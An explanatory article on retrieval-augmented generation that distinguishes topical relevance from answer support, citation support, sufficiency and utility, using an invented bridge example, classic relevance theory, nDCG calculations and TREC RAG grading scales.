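# Relevance versus support in retrieval-augmented generation

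## What it means for a passage to be relevant and to support an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves passages of text and a language model writes its answer from them. Search assistants and chatbots that answer questions about a company's documents use this method. Without retrieval, a language model can draw only on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong.

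Topical relevance is the degree to which a passage is about the subject of the question. Answer support, or supportiveness, is the degree to which a passage contains information from which a reader could state or derive all or part of the answer. A passage can be relevant and still contain nothing from which the answer follows. This is easy to miss, and it matters because the retrieved passages limit how good the answer can be. Search engines have been optimised for topical relevance for decades, but researchers are still working out how far that also serves a system that has to produce an answer.

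### The pipeline

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks and used a neural network to turn each into a vector. The retriever, the component that finds candidate passages, also turned the question into a vector and picked the chunks whose vectors matched it best, using five or ten during training. The generator, a language model called BART-large, then wrote an answer from the question and the retrieved text. The retriever had already learned, from two sets of trivia and search questions, to find documents that contain the answers, so from the start its training target was closer to supporting an answer than to matching a topic.

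Later systems work at a larger scale and usually add a reranker, a slower but more accurate model that reorders the candidates before the best ones go into the generator's prompt. The 2024 RAG track at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a good reference point, where research groups run their systems on shared questions and the organisers grade the results. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes the track's collection of about 113.5 million web passages, each ten sentences long and overlapping the next by five. Systems had to split their answers into sentences and cite the passages each sentence was based on.

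A retriever of this kind returns its top passages whether or not any of them contains the answer, and the generator gets them unless someone adds a separate check.

### The Millbrook bridge

Suppose someone asks when the Millbrook bridge opened, and the retriever returns four passages. (The bridge is invented.)

- P1 describes the bridge's design and gives no date.
- P2 contains the sentence "The Millbrook bridge opened in 1931."
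- P3 mentions that the bridge opened four years after the Millbrook tunnel.
- P4 gives 1927 as the year the tunnel opened. The bridge does not come up.

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. P2 alone entails that the bridge opened in 1931. P3 and P4 have to be combined, because the reader has to add four to 1927. Even together they don't strictly entail the date, because a tunnel that opened in November 1927 and a bridge that opened in January 1932 are also "four years" apart in ordinary speech. Language researchers therefore tend to use a looser standard. Under the version in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, which goes back to a 2006 paper by Dagan and colleagues, one text entails another if a person who reads the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. P3 and P4 together meet that standard.

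### Five judgements

People use "relevant" and "supported" for at least five different judgements, which are easiest to tell apart by what each one compares.

| Judgement | What it compares | In the Millbrook case |
|---|---|---|
| Topical relevance | Question and passage | P1, P2 and P3 are on topic, P4 barely |
| Answer support | Question and passage | P2 gives the whole answer, P3 and P4 a part each, P1 nothing |
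| Citation support | A sentence already written and the passage attached to it | "The bridge opened in 1931", citing P1, has no support |
| Sufficiency | Question and a whole set of passages | P3 with P4 is enough, P1 with P3 is not |
| Utility | A passage and one particular generator | P2 adds nothing for a model that already answers 1931 |

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe **topical relevance** as "aboutness" in *Beyond Relevance*. They say it has long dominated partly because annotators can label it far more easily than usefulness, which depends on who is asking and why. A passage can be topically relevant without answering the question. The annotation guidelines in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), written for evidence about factual claims, count evidence as relevant if it concerns the same people, places or organisations as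 the claim, even when it leaves the claim undecided. P1 would easily meet that rule, and P4 probably would too.

Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, give the most explicit definition of answer support. They break a question into the pieces of information its answer requires and check the document for each one. Support is direct if the document contains the piece, and derivational if the document contains something from which a reader could derive or explain it. A document gets credit if it supports even one piece. Their example of derivational support is a company's quarterly report for a question about its share price over the next three months. The report may never discuss future prices, but an answer could draw on its figures.

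They also draw a two-by-two grid of relevance against support. P1 falls in the cell for documents that match the topic but contribute nothing, P2 in the cell for direct support, and P4 in the cell for derivational support with low relevance. P3 doesn't fit naturally in any cell, because it is on topic but its support is derivational. Their formal definition does cover P3, so the grid is best taken as an illustration.

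P4 is harder to grade because Zhong and colleagues judge each document independently, and a grader who sees only the question and P4 has no reason to think that a tunnel matters. To give P4 partial credit, a grader must have seen P3 or worked out the chain of reasoning some other way.

Another of their examples is less convincing. Someone asks for the actor Donnie Yen's actual height, and a page contains an opinion that he is under 169 cm. Zhong and colleagues rate this as highly relevant but of little help, because it is a bare assertion. P2 is also a bare assertion, and it answers the question completely. The height remark lacks a definite figure and any reason to believe it, and they judge whether a claim is believable in a separate, later stage of their framework.

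When a question needs a longer answer than a single year, researchers often list what the answer should contain as nuggets, each an atomic piece of information. The method dates from TREC's 2003 question answering track, and *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) automates it with a language model. The paper keeps the original division between vital nuggets, which a good answer must have, and okay nuggets, which are welcome but not required. For a question on how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, one vital nugget is that they sold slaves to European traders, and one okay nugget is that their actions did lasting harm to Africa. The Millbrook question has a single vital nugget, the year. If the user had asked for a short history of the bridge, its design would probably be a nugget too, and P1 would support part of the answer.

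**Citation support** can be judged only after the system has written an answer. Thakur and colleagues graded whether a cited passage gave each answer sentence full, partial or no support, and they counted sentences without citations as unsupported. The usual test comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A source P supports a sentence s if a typical listener would accept the statement "According to P, s". The listener interprets s in its context, so "it opened in 1931" first becomes "the Millbrook bridge opened in 1931". The test also allows simple derivations. For example, Rashkin and colleagues accept that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, based on a passage that gives only his birth date and the album's release date.

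Citation support and answer support can each occur without the other. A sentence about the bridge's arches that cites P1 can have full citation support and not help answer the question. "The bridge opened in 1931", citing P1, is a correct answer, but P1 doesn't support it, even though P2 was available to cite. Derived answers are also hard to judge in practice. To save money, the TREC judges checked only the first passage that each sentence cited, so they would have checked an answer that rested on P3 and P4 against P3 alone and given it partial support at best.

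**Sufficiency** is a property of a set of passages. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. Unlike an entailment check, which tests whether the text supports a known answer, a sufficiency check needs no answer in advance, so a system can run it before generating one. The definition allows reasoning across passages but not inventing links between them. P3 and P4 together are sufficient, but P3 and P1 are not, because neither dates the tunnel. Contradictory information can also make a context insufficient, as could happen if P2 gave 1935 and were added to P3 and P4.

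**Utility** is the measured change in a given generator's answer when it receives a passage. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define it for a passage *d*, a question *q* and a model *L* as

$$u(d; L, q) = \mathrm{Acc}(L(q, d)) - \mathrm{Acc}(L(q, \varnothing))$$

that is, the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy with no passage at all. They score an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer as a string. If a model already answers 1931 unaided, P2 has a utility of zero, although its support is perfect. P3 is stranger. A model that has learned the tunnel's date from its training data could get the answer from P3 alone, while a model that has not would gain nothing. Since the formula takes one passage at a time, P3 and P4 could both score zero for a model that would answer correctly with the pair, a limitation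 that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their tests on three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1-8B bear out the dependence on the generator: each model did best with the passages that had helped that same model. Passages that people had marked as good evidence were often second best.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Supportiveness-based Knowledge Rewriting for Retrieval-augmented Language Modeling* (2024) uses "supportiveness" for a score based on a model's perplexity (how unexpected a text is to the model) with and without the retrieved passage. This score measures a form of utility, so a result about "supportiveness" may not be about whether a passage supports an answer.

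### Scoring a ranked list

Retrieval researchers usually summarise the quality of a ranked list in one number, most often normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) developed this measure in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*. To calculate it, researchers divide each passage's grade by a number that grows with its rank, add up the results, and divide the total by the total for the best possible order. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the passages with the best grades come first.

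Suppose the retriever ranks four passages in the order P1, P3, P2, P4. Their topical grades are 2, 2, 2 and 1, and their support grades are 0, 1, 2 and 1, where 2 means the passage supports the whole answer, 1 part of it and 0 none of it. The usual divisor today is log₂(rank + 1).

| Rank | Passage | Divisor | Topical grade | Divided | Support grade | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | 1.000 | 2 | 2.000 | 0 | 0.000 |
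| 2 | P3 | 1.585 | 2 | 1.262 | 1 | 0.631 |
| 3 | P2 | 2.000 | 2 | 1.000 | 2 | 1.000 |
| 4 | P4 | 2.322 | 1 | 0.431 | 1 | 0.431 |
| Total | | | | 4.693 | | 2.062 |

The topical grades are already in descending order, which is the best possible order, so the topical nDCG is 4.693 / 4.693 = 1.00. For support, the best order is P2, P3, P4, P1, with a total of 2/1 + 1/1.585 + 1/2 + 0 = 3.131. The same list therefore has a support nDCG of only 2.062 / 3.131 = 0.66.

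If a reranker then puts the passages in the best order for support, the support score rises to 1.00 and the topical score falls from 1.00 to 0.985. Someone who looked only at the topical score would see a small loss, even though the reranker had moved the passage containing the answer from third place to first.

These figures use linear gain, which counts each grade at face value. Many web search teams instead use 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which makes the top grade count for more and gives 0.62 here. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original formula divides by the logarithm of the rank itself and does not discount the top rank, which gives 0.76. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match. nDCG with support grades still adds up credit for individual passages, so P3 earns credit even when P4 is missing from the list and the year cannot be determined.

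### When a model reads the passages

Järvelin and Kekäläinen justified the discount by arguing that users are less likely to look at a document the lower it is in the list. A person who opens P1 and finds no date loses a few seconds and moves on to the next result, so a system that ranks by topic and leaves the reader to find the answer does a reasonable job.

A generator works differently, since every passage in the prompt feeds into a single answer. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects older retrieval scores such as nDCG. They placed one relevant passage at different positions in a list of irrelevant ones and gave the list to Qwen 2.5 7B. nDCG fell steadily as the passage moved down the list, but the model's accuracy was lowest when the passage was in the middle and recovered towards the end.

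Trappolini and colleagues also measured the effect of distracting passages, which are on topic but lack the answer and can lead the generator to a wrong one. They scored each irrelevant passage by how likely the model was to answer, instead of declining, when given only that passage. They then gave six models from 2023 to 2025 one relevant passage with either four weak distractors or four strong ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the strong distractors; for Qwen 2.5 7B it fell from 87.78% to 78.67%. nDCG is identical in the two conditions because passages graded zero don't contribute to it. The researchers chose the distractors from the two extremes, so the typical loss of accuracy in a working system is probably smaller. In the Millbrook case, P4 is the obvious distractor because it contains a year, and a generator given only P1 and P4 might well answer 1927.

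A system could avoid this by declining to answer. But Joren and colleagues found that strong models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5), which did very well when the context was sufficient, often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not.

A system can still sometimes answer correctly without a supporting passage. In Lewis and colleagues' 2020 experiments on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Some of those answers must have come from the model's memory, and some may have been derived from the retrieved documents, since a search for the string "1931" would also miss P3 and P4.

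The user is also less likely to catch the mistake, because few people open the pages behind an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on browsing data from 900 US adults. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary in March 2025, compared with 15% of searches without one. Only about 1% clicked a source inside the summary. Searches that trigger a summary may need fewer clicks anyway, so the summary may not account for the whole gap.

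### Support and truth

Of these judgements, only utility involves checking whether the answer is correct. If P2 contains a misprint and the bridge opened in 1913, P2 still fully supports "1931", and a sentence that cites it for that date has full citation support. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave out truth and recommend measuring source quality separately. Zhong and colleagues assess trustworthiness in its own stage after support, checking the source, whether the information is still current, and whether other evidence bears out the claims. Joren and colleagues let a sufficient context contain a wrong answer, because a system in use has no answer key.

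## Theories of relevance as topic match and as logical inference

In 1971, the information scientist William Cooper defined a text's relevance by what follows from it, regardless of its subject, and called this logical relevance. Most search systems instead matched topics, and later theorists have mostly tried to find a workable compromise.

### Cooper's minimal premises

Cooper first turns the question into statements. "Did the Millbrook bridge open in 1931?" becomes two statements, that it did and that it did not. "When did the Millbrook bridge open?" becomes one statement for each possible year. A premise set for one of these statements is a group of stored sentences that together entail it. The set is minimal if removing any sentence breaks the inference. A stored sentence is logically relevant if it belongs to a minimal premise set for at least one of the statements, and a document is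 relevant if it contains such a sentence.

Suppose each Millbrook passage is a single sentence, and "four years after" in P3 means the difference between two calendar years. P2 is a minimal premise set by itself. P3 and P4 form another, since P4 gives the tunnel's date as 1927 and adding the four years in P3 gives 1931. Neither P3 nor P4 entails the answer alone, but both are logically relevant because the inference requires both.

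P1 is not relevant. The answer follows from P1 and P2 together, but that set isn't minimal because the answer also follows from P2 alone. The minimality condition is needed because adding a premise never breaks an inference in classical logic. Without the condition, every sentence in the collection would count as relevant when combined with P2.

Whether P4 is relevant also depends on what else is in the collection. If someone deletes P3, P4 stops being relevant, even though its text is unchanged. Logical relevance is therefore a relation between a sentence, a question and a whole collection, which makes it awkward for any system that scores passages one at a time.

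The definition also fails when stored sentences contradict each other, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If two stored sentences contradict each other about the price of wheat, together they entail that the bridge opened in 1931, though neither does so alone. Both would then be relevant to every question. The obvious repair is to admit only consistent premise sets. Logicians have also built systems of "relevance logic" that block such inferences, but Saracevic (2007), a review of three decades of work on relevance, found that nobody had yet used them to study relevance in information science.

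The larger problem for a working search engine is that logical relevance has no degrees. P2 and P4 count as equally relevant, and so would a long page with one usable premise. Ordinary prose also rarely entails anything strictly. If "four years" is read loosely, as it usually is, P3 and P4 no longer entail one specific year, so neither counts as relevant.

### What the reader already knows

In 1973, Patrick Wilson revised Cooper's idea under the name situational relevance. Wilson still defined relevance through inference, but from premises that include what a particular person already knows to conclusions that answer questions that person cares about. He also allowed inductive inference, so a piece of information counts as evidence if it raises or lowers the probability of a conclusion, given everything else the person believes.

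In the Millbrook case, a local historian who knows that the tunnel opened in 1927 needs only P3, because P4 adds nothing new. A visitor who knows nothing about the town needs both. Utility depends on the generator in the same way, though this dependence was worked out for people half a century earlier.

Wilson also saw why topical search tends to miss passages like P4. According to White, in *Patrick Wilson*, Wilson's 1977 book lists several obstacles for library users, including that items that would be useful together can be hard to find because their topics differ. Saracevic describes how Don Swanson and Neil Smalheiser spent a decade connecting areas of the medical literature that nobody had linked, and how clinical tests later confirmed some of the connections. The best-known connection is between reports that fish oil makes blood less viscous and reports that patients with Raynaud's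 syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. Neither set of papers was about fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

By the 1990s information science had accumulated several notions of relevance, and Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, sorted them into five kinds according to what each one relates a text to:

- System relevance relates it to the query as the search algorithm processes it. Whatever the algorithm returns is relevant in this sense.
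- Topical relevance relates it to the subject of the query. The test is whether the text is about that subject.
- Cognitive relevance, or pertinence, relates it to what the user knows and needs to know, so novelty counts.
- Situational relevance, or utility, relates it to the user's task. The test is whether the text helps with a decision or a problem.
- Motivational relevance relates it to the user's goals and intentions, with satisfaction as one test.

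("Utility" here means usefulness to a person. It is not the measured change in a generator's accuracy.)

Saracevic argued that the five kinds of relevance depend on one another and that none is the only one that counts. Answer support isn't among them. Topical relevance concerns only the subject, and cognitive and situational relevance depend on a particular user. Whether 1931 follows from P3 and P4 depends on the texts, the question, and a little shared knowledge of arithmetic and English. Cooper's definition covers that relation, but the 2007 review left out this kind of logical work because the work dealt mainly with applying logic inside search systems.

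The same review also distinguishes the relevance that search systems create by matching a query to texts from the relevance that people derive by reasoning from what they find. Experts can derive more than novices. Saracevic treated the distinction as a continuum and allowed that a clever enough system might do some deriving. A generator does so when it adds four to 1927, but the retriever may still only match, in which case the generator never receives P4.

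### Scoring a document by whether it implies the query

In 1986 C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed treating inference as a matter of degree. A system would score a document *d* for a query *q* by P(d → q), the probability that the document implies the query. In *An Outline of a General Model for Information Retrieval Systems*, Nie (1988) explains that the implication needs a measure of strength because it is plausible rather than strict.

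The simplest version treats documents and queries as sets of index terms. The strength of the implication is then the share of the query's terms that appear in the document. Suppose the query is {Millbrook, bridge, opened}:

| Passage | Query terms present | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P1: "The Millbrook bridge has three stone arches" | Millbrook, bridge | 0.67 |
| P2: "The Millbrook bridge opened in 1931" | all three | 1.00 |
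| P3: "The Millbrook bridge opened four years after the Millbrook tunnel" | all three | 1.00 |
| P4: "The Millbrook tunnel opened in 1927" | Millbrook, opened | 0.67 |

The score is written in logical notation but measures topic match. P1 gets the same score as P4 even though it is useless here, and "Nobody remembers when the Millbrook bridge opened" would get a perfect 1.00.

One problem is that a question isn't a statement, so no document can imply it in the ordinary sense. In practice, "the document implies the query" comes to mean "the document mentions what the query mentions". Cooper had avoided this by replacing the question with its possible answers.

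Van Rijsbergen's proposal included a more promising idea, the logical uncertainty principle. As quoted in *Sense Resolution Properties of Logical Imaging* (Crestani, Sanderson and Van Rijsbergen, 1995), it holds that the uncertainty of an implication depends on "the minimal extent to which we have to add information" to make it true. If the answer "the bridge opened in 1931" replaces the query, this starts to look like a measure of partial support. P2 needs nothing added, P3 needs the tunnel's year, and P4 needs the interval.

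But P1 also needs only one more fact, the year the bridge opened, so counting missing facts gives it the same score as P3 and P4. P3 also doesn't narrow down the date by itself, because someone who has no idea when the tunnel opened learns nothing from it about the decade. P3 and P4 are informative about the answer only in combination. Nie partly solves this by making the measure relative to the system's existing knowledge, so information that the system has or can infer adds no uncertainty. For a system that has the tunnel's date, P3 is as good as P2, while P1 is still missing the answer.

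Crestani and van Rijsbergen wrote in *Information Retrieval by Logical Imaging* (1995) that earlier attempts to compute the implication for real documents had not had much success. Their method gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. It moves the probability of each word missing from a document to the most similar word that is present, then scores the document by adding up the probabilities of its words that are also in the query.

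Their experiments showed better retrieval, but an invented example in the paper with Sanderson shows how far the method is from inference. The query is "bat, cricket". One document, about sport, contains "bat" and "hit", and another, about the animal, contains "bat" and "night". In the sport document, "hit" takes probability from words such as "cricket" and "ball", which leaves "bat" with 0.4. In the animal document, "bat" has no such competition and gets 0.95, so that document ranks far higher.

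### Inference as an ordinary reader makes it

Researchers in language processing replaced formal logic with human judgment. The looser entailment standard of the PASCAL challenges also lets the reader use common background knowledge, so P3 and P4 together meet it without a special reading of "four years".

Replacing "must" with "most likely" gives up two properties of strict logic. In strict logic, if each sentence of an answer follows from the passages, so does the whole answer. But if each of ten sentences has a 95% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A strict inference also still holds when new information is added, whereas a likely one may not. If a new passage dates the tunnel's opening to 30 December 1927, the bridge could easily have opened in early 1932, and the case for 1931 is much weaker even though the two original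 passages are unchanged.

The "According to P, s" test of Rashkin and colleagues, which they call "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), allows everyday inferences as readily as textual entailment does, but in other respects it is stricter than logic. "The bridge opened in 1931 or it did not" follows logically from P1, as it does from any text, but nobody would accept "According to P1, the bridge opened in 1931 or it did not." A passage that contradicts itself logically entails every statement, but under AIS it could be cited for almost none of them.

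It is less clear how much the listener may add. A reader of P2 would certainly infer that the bridge opened between the two world wars, but P2 does not mention the wars, so it is harder to say whether this is true "according to P2".

Both standards can be applied only to a finished statement, but a retriever has to decide which passages to keep before there is an answer, using only the question.

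### The Answer Support definition

Zhong and colleagues, a team from Baidu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published their definition of answer support in September 2026 for use at that earlier stage. They write N(q) for the set of informational requirements of a question *q*, which play much the same part as nuggets, and check document *d* for direct or derivational support for each requirement *n*ᵢ:

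$$\mathrm{AS}(q,d) = \mathrm{Agg}\big(\{\mathrm{Direct}(n_i,d) \lor \mathrm{Deriv}(n_i,d)\}_{n_i \in \mathcal{N}(q)}\big)$$

The symbol ∨ means "or", so either kind of support earns the credit, and having both earns no more. Agg combines the results for all the requirements into one score.

The definition does not specify Agg, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose the user wants a short history of the bridge that covers the year, the builder, the design and the cost. P1 meets one of these four requirements and another page meets three. If Agg is the share of requirements met, P1 scores 0.25 and the other page scores 0.75. If Agg depends only on whether a page meets at least one requirement, the two tie.

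Unlike Cooper's definition, this one allows loose inference and degrees of relevance. A document's relevance also doesn't depend on the rest of the collection, which makes the definition usable in a ranker.

Here is the grid of relevance against support with the two main examples in place:

| | High relevance | Low relevance |
|---|---|---|
| **With support** | Direct support: the document contains information that belongs in the answer | Derivational support: the document contains information from which to derive the answer (the quarterly report, for a question about future share prices) |
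| **Without support** | Topic match only: the document matches the query and adds nothing to the answer (the remark about Donnie Yen's height) | No contribution |

The top row links the kind of support to the level of relevance. P3 is an exception in one direction, and a document can also be an exception in the other. For example, a long history of the county's railways might mention in passing that the Millbrook bridge opened in 1931. It is barely about the bridge, but it directly supports the opening date. The formula handles this case too.

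### Is a bare assertion low in support?

The height example conflicts with the formula. Zhong and colleagues give the "I feel" remark about Donnie Yen little credit because it offers nothing beyond the conclusion, but the formula has no term for reasons or evidence. The question seems to have one requirement, his height, and the remark addresses it by giving an upper limit of 169 cm. Doubts about the source can't lower the score either, because they are handled at the later stage.

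The example works if the question has a second requirement. People who ask for an "actual" height have usually seen a published figure and distrust it, so they are arguably also asking for evidence that would settle the matter, which the remark doesn't provide. Low support is then a fair verdict, but it depends on the list of requirements, which the definition takes as given.

If the page flatly stated a height in centimetres, still without evidence, a user who simply wanted the number would have a complete answer, and a generator could write it down. Under Cooper's definition, the statement would be a minimal premise set by itself. With the "I feel" restored, a typical reader would infer only that somebody holds this opinion, and the page could properly support only the sentence "one writer thinks he is under 169 cm". The original remark is weak because it is vague and hedged, so it doesn't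 show that bare assertions in general support little.

For factual questions, a passage that states the answer outright provides the highest possible support. Zhong and colleagues have a better case with "why" and "how" questions, where the reasons are part of what the user asked for. Their case is also better when sources disagree, because a generator given two conflicting figures and no grounds for either has little basis for choosing between them.

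### Does a weak premise support anything?

The quarterly report raises the opposite problem. No forecast of the share price follows from it in Cooper's sense, and a typical reader wouldn't conclude from it that the price will most likely rise. On Wilson's inductive view, it counts as evidence if it changes the probability at all, but the change may be tiny. If share prices already reflect published accounts, as the efficient-market hypothesis holds, an old report is almost no help in predicting the price over the next three months.

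The formula sets no minimum strength for a derivation. Interest rates also affect share prices, as do exchange rates and, for an ice cream company, the weather. If any shift in probability counts as support, a great many documents support the forecast, and the category becomes nearly as broad as the topical relevance it was meant to improve on. P3 and P4 are each weak alone but together settle the answer, whereas the report and many similar documents would still leave the price uncertain.

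The label also depends on which requirements someone lists. If the only requirement is the future price, the report gives at best derivational support. If the list includes "recent financial performance", which any sensible answer would discuss, the report gives direct support for that item.

The attribution test gives the most usable result. The report can support a sentence such as "revenue grew last quarter" but not "the price will rise". So it supports part of a good answer, the considerations behind a forecast, but a system that cites it for the forecast itself has made an unsupported claim.

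These boundary cases matter in practice because Zhong and colleagues train a ranker on the definition. Documents that state answer content or supply premises are positive examples, and on-topic documents that contribute nothing are hard negatives. A labeller who follows the formula would label a page that states the answer outright as positive, but one who generalises from the height example might label it negative, which would train the ranker to rank passages like P2 lower.

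## The grading scales for relevance and for support

Many of the grades researchers give passages follow scales from TREC, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. NIST trains people to judge passages, and language models now do part of the judging. A passage must contain some of the answer, not just match the topic, to score above the two lowest relevance levels.

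### Relevance grades

The older relevance scale has four grades and comes from TREC's Deep Learning track, which tested search systems from 2019 to 2023. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) copies the scale into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool it describes, also called UMBRELA, is an open-source version of a grading method from Microsoft's Bing. The TREC 2024 RAG track used the UMBRELA tool. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) tries the same prompt on other language models.

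In 2025 the RAG track replaced short queries with narratives, which are requests two or three sentences long. The organisers split each narrative into sub-narratives, in effect sub-questions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-grade scale based on how many of these a passage answers.

| Grade | UMBRELA prompt | 2025 RAG track |
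|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with the query | Unrelated to the narrative |
| 1 | Seems related but doesn't answer the query | Related, but answers no sub-question |
| 2 | Has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material | Answers one sub-question in detail |
| 3 | Is dedicated to the query and has the exact answer | Answers two or three |
| 4 | (not used) | Answers four or more |

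In both columns, grade 1 means the passage is on topic but has no answer. The step from 0 to 1 therefore depends on topic, and the step from 1 to 2 depends on answer support. Above 2, clearer and more focused passages get higher grades on the older scale, while broader passages get higher grades on the 2025 scale.

Researchers often reduce the four grades to two, which makes the overlap with support even clearer. In the UMBRELA paper, Upadhyay and colleagues merge grades 0 and 1 into "non-relevant" and grades 2 and 3 into "relevant". P1 is then non-relevant, although it is entirely about the Millbrook bridge. TREC relevance and answer support therefore partly measure the same thing, so a high correlation between them in an experiment would not be surprising.

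Besides its four definitions, the UMBRELA prompt includes an instruction that describes the same grades by topic alone. A passage gets 1 if it is only somewhat related to the topic, 2 if it has something very important about the topic along with extra material, and 3 if it refers only to the topic. P1 is a short sentence only about the bridge, so a model that took the bridge as the topic could reasonably give it a 3, although the definitions clearly make it a 1. The model must also consider how trustworthy the passage is before grading, so P2 could lose marks for coming from a doubtful website even though it states the whole answer.

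The wording changed for the 2024 track. In the version that Campos, Craswell and colleagues (2024) describe, a grade 1 passage contains no part of an answer. Grades 2 and 3 both go to passages with a partial or complete answer, but grade 3 passages are clearer and more focused. This fits longer questions better, since one passage rarely answers all of a broad question. But the top grade no longer implies the most support. If a judge accepts "four years after the tunnel" as part of an answer, P3 could get a 3 because it is short and to the point. A long history of the county's railways that mentions the 1931 opening in passing would get a 2, although it contains the whole answer.

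Human judges don't always keep to the definitions either. Upadhyay and colleagues looked at passages that GPT-4o had graded 0 and a person had graded 3. One was about the design of the Thai flag, while the query was about the daily life of Thai people. So a grade of 3 in the data usually means that the passage contains an answer.

The line between 0 and 1 also had a practical effect in 2024. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025), the page that hosts the track's data, lists five judging methods. In one, people graded passages without help from a model. In the other four, NIST first removed every passage that UMBRELA had graded 0, and in three of these the judge also saw the model's grade. P4 never mentions the bridge, so a model that compares it with the question could easily give it 0, and no person would then see it. This filtering saves a lot of labour, but it tests topic before anyone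 tests support, so it can remove a passage that supplies half of a derivation.

### Counting sub-questions

One of the 2025 narratives is about the effects of sport on society. The user is interested in athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and in how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. GPT-4.1 nano drafted sub-narratives for each narrative, GPT-4.1 refined them, and people reviewed them. The sports narrative has nine, including "Athlete compensation issues" and "Inclusion in sports".

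The overview shows two graded documents for it. One is an essay on sport as a mirror of society's values, which covers only the societal impact and gets a 2. The other describes college scholarships, the racial integration of several sports and the influence of big business, covering about four sub-narratives, and gets a 4.

This grade measures breadth. A passage that fully answers one part of a narrative gets a 2. "When did the Millbrook bridge open?" has only one part, so 2 is the best grade P2 can get. The scale also doesn't account for how important each part is, even though the models had marked every sub-narrative as vital or okay. A passage on two minor parts gets a higher grade than one that fully answers only the central part.

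The organisers also had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Thinking 32B and two sizes of GPT-OSS do the grading. Under the prompt, a sub-narrative counts only if the passage covers it in detail, not if the passage merely mentions it. This rule makes sense for "inclusion in sports", which a passage can easily touch on without telling the reader anything, but it is awkward for a date. "The Millbrook bridge opened in 1931" gives all the detail the question needs, but a model that took the rule literally might call it a mention and give P2 a 1.

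The prompt has another rule that the published scale for human judges lacks. The model lowers the grade by 1 if the passage has some material unrelated to the narrative, and by 2 if it has a lot. A passage that answers one sub-question amid a lot of unrelated text therefore drops from 2 to 0, the grade for a passage that has nothing to do with the narrative. The essay on society's values has a published grade of 2, but it ends with an advertisement for an essay-writing service. Under the model's rule it should probably get a 1, the same as a passage that answers nothing.

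Clutter in a passage may make a generator do worse, since the generator has to read all of it. But clutter is separate from support, and a reader can't tell from a single grade whether clutter or a lack of support lowered it. Someone who uses the model's grades to find passages without answers will also collect passages that contain both an answer and an advertisement.

For 2025, models drew up the list of nuggets from every document graded 1 or higher. Including grade 1 seems right, because a passage like P3 can contain a usable piece of information without answering any sub-question by itself.

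It is harder to decide whether grade 1 should earn credit in a retrieval score. If the ten best passages for a question all have grade 3 and a system returns ten passages of grade 1 instead, its nDCG is 1/3 with linear gain and 1/7 with the exponential gain common in web search, even though none of the returned passages answers the question.

RAGTIME, a TREC track on writing reports from news articles in four languages, takes a stricter line. Its judges also use four levels, which Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, define by how a report writer would use the document:

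- Very valuable (3 points): the information belongs in the report's lead paragraph.
- Valuable (1 point): it belongs in the report, but less prominently.
- Topical (0 points): the document only mentions or touches on the topic.
- Irrelevant (0 points): the document doesn't relate to the topic.

Judges still record whether a document is on topic, but topicality alone earns nothing. Ten topical documents would get an nDCG of zero.

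### Support grades

The RAG track's support grades apply to a pair, an answer sentence and a passage that the sentence cites. Each grade has a weight:

- Full support (1): the passage backs all the information in the sentence.
- Partial support (0.5): the passage backs some of it.
- No support (0): the passage backs none of it.

Thakur and colleagues combine the weights into two scores for a whole answer:

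$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\text{sum of weights}}{\text{number of judged citations}} \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{sum of weights}}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

Their example is a three-sentence answer. One sentence cites a passage that partly supports it, another cites a passage that fully supports it, and the last cites nothing. The weights add up to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives a weighted precision of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a weighted recall of 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The sentence without a citation lowers recall but doesn't affect precision.

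Thakur and colleagues intend precision to penalise too many citations and recall to penalise too few. In practice precision doesn't penalise extra citations, because the judges check only the first passage that each sentence cites. In 2024 a system could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and if the first was good, nineteen useless ones would not lower its score. The two scores are identical when every sentence has at least one citation. The 2025 track's judges also checked only the first citation.

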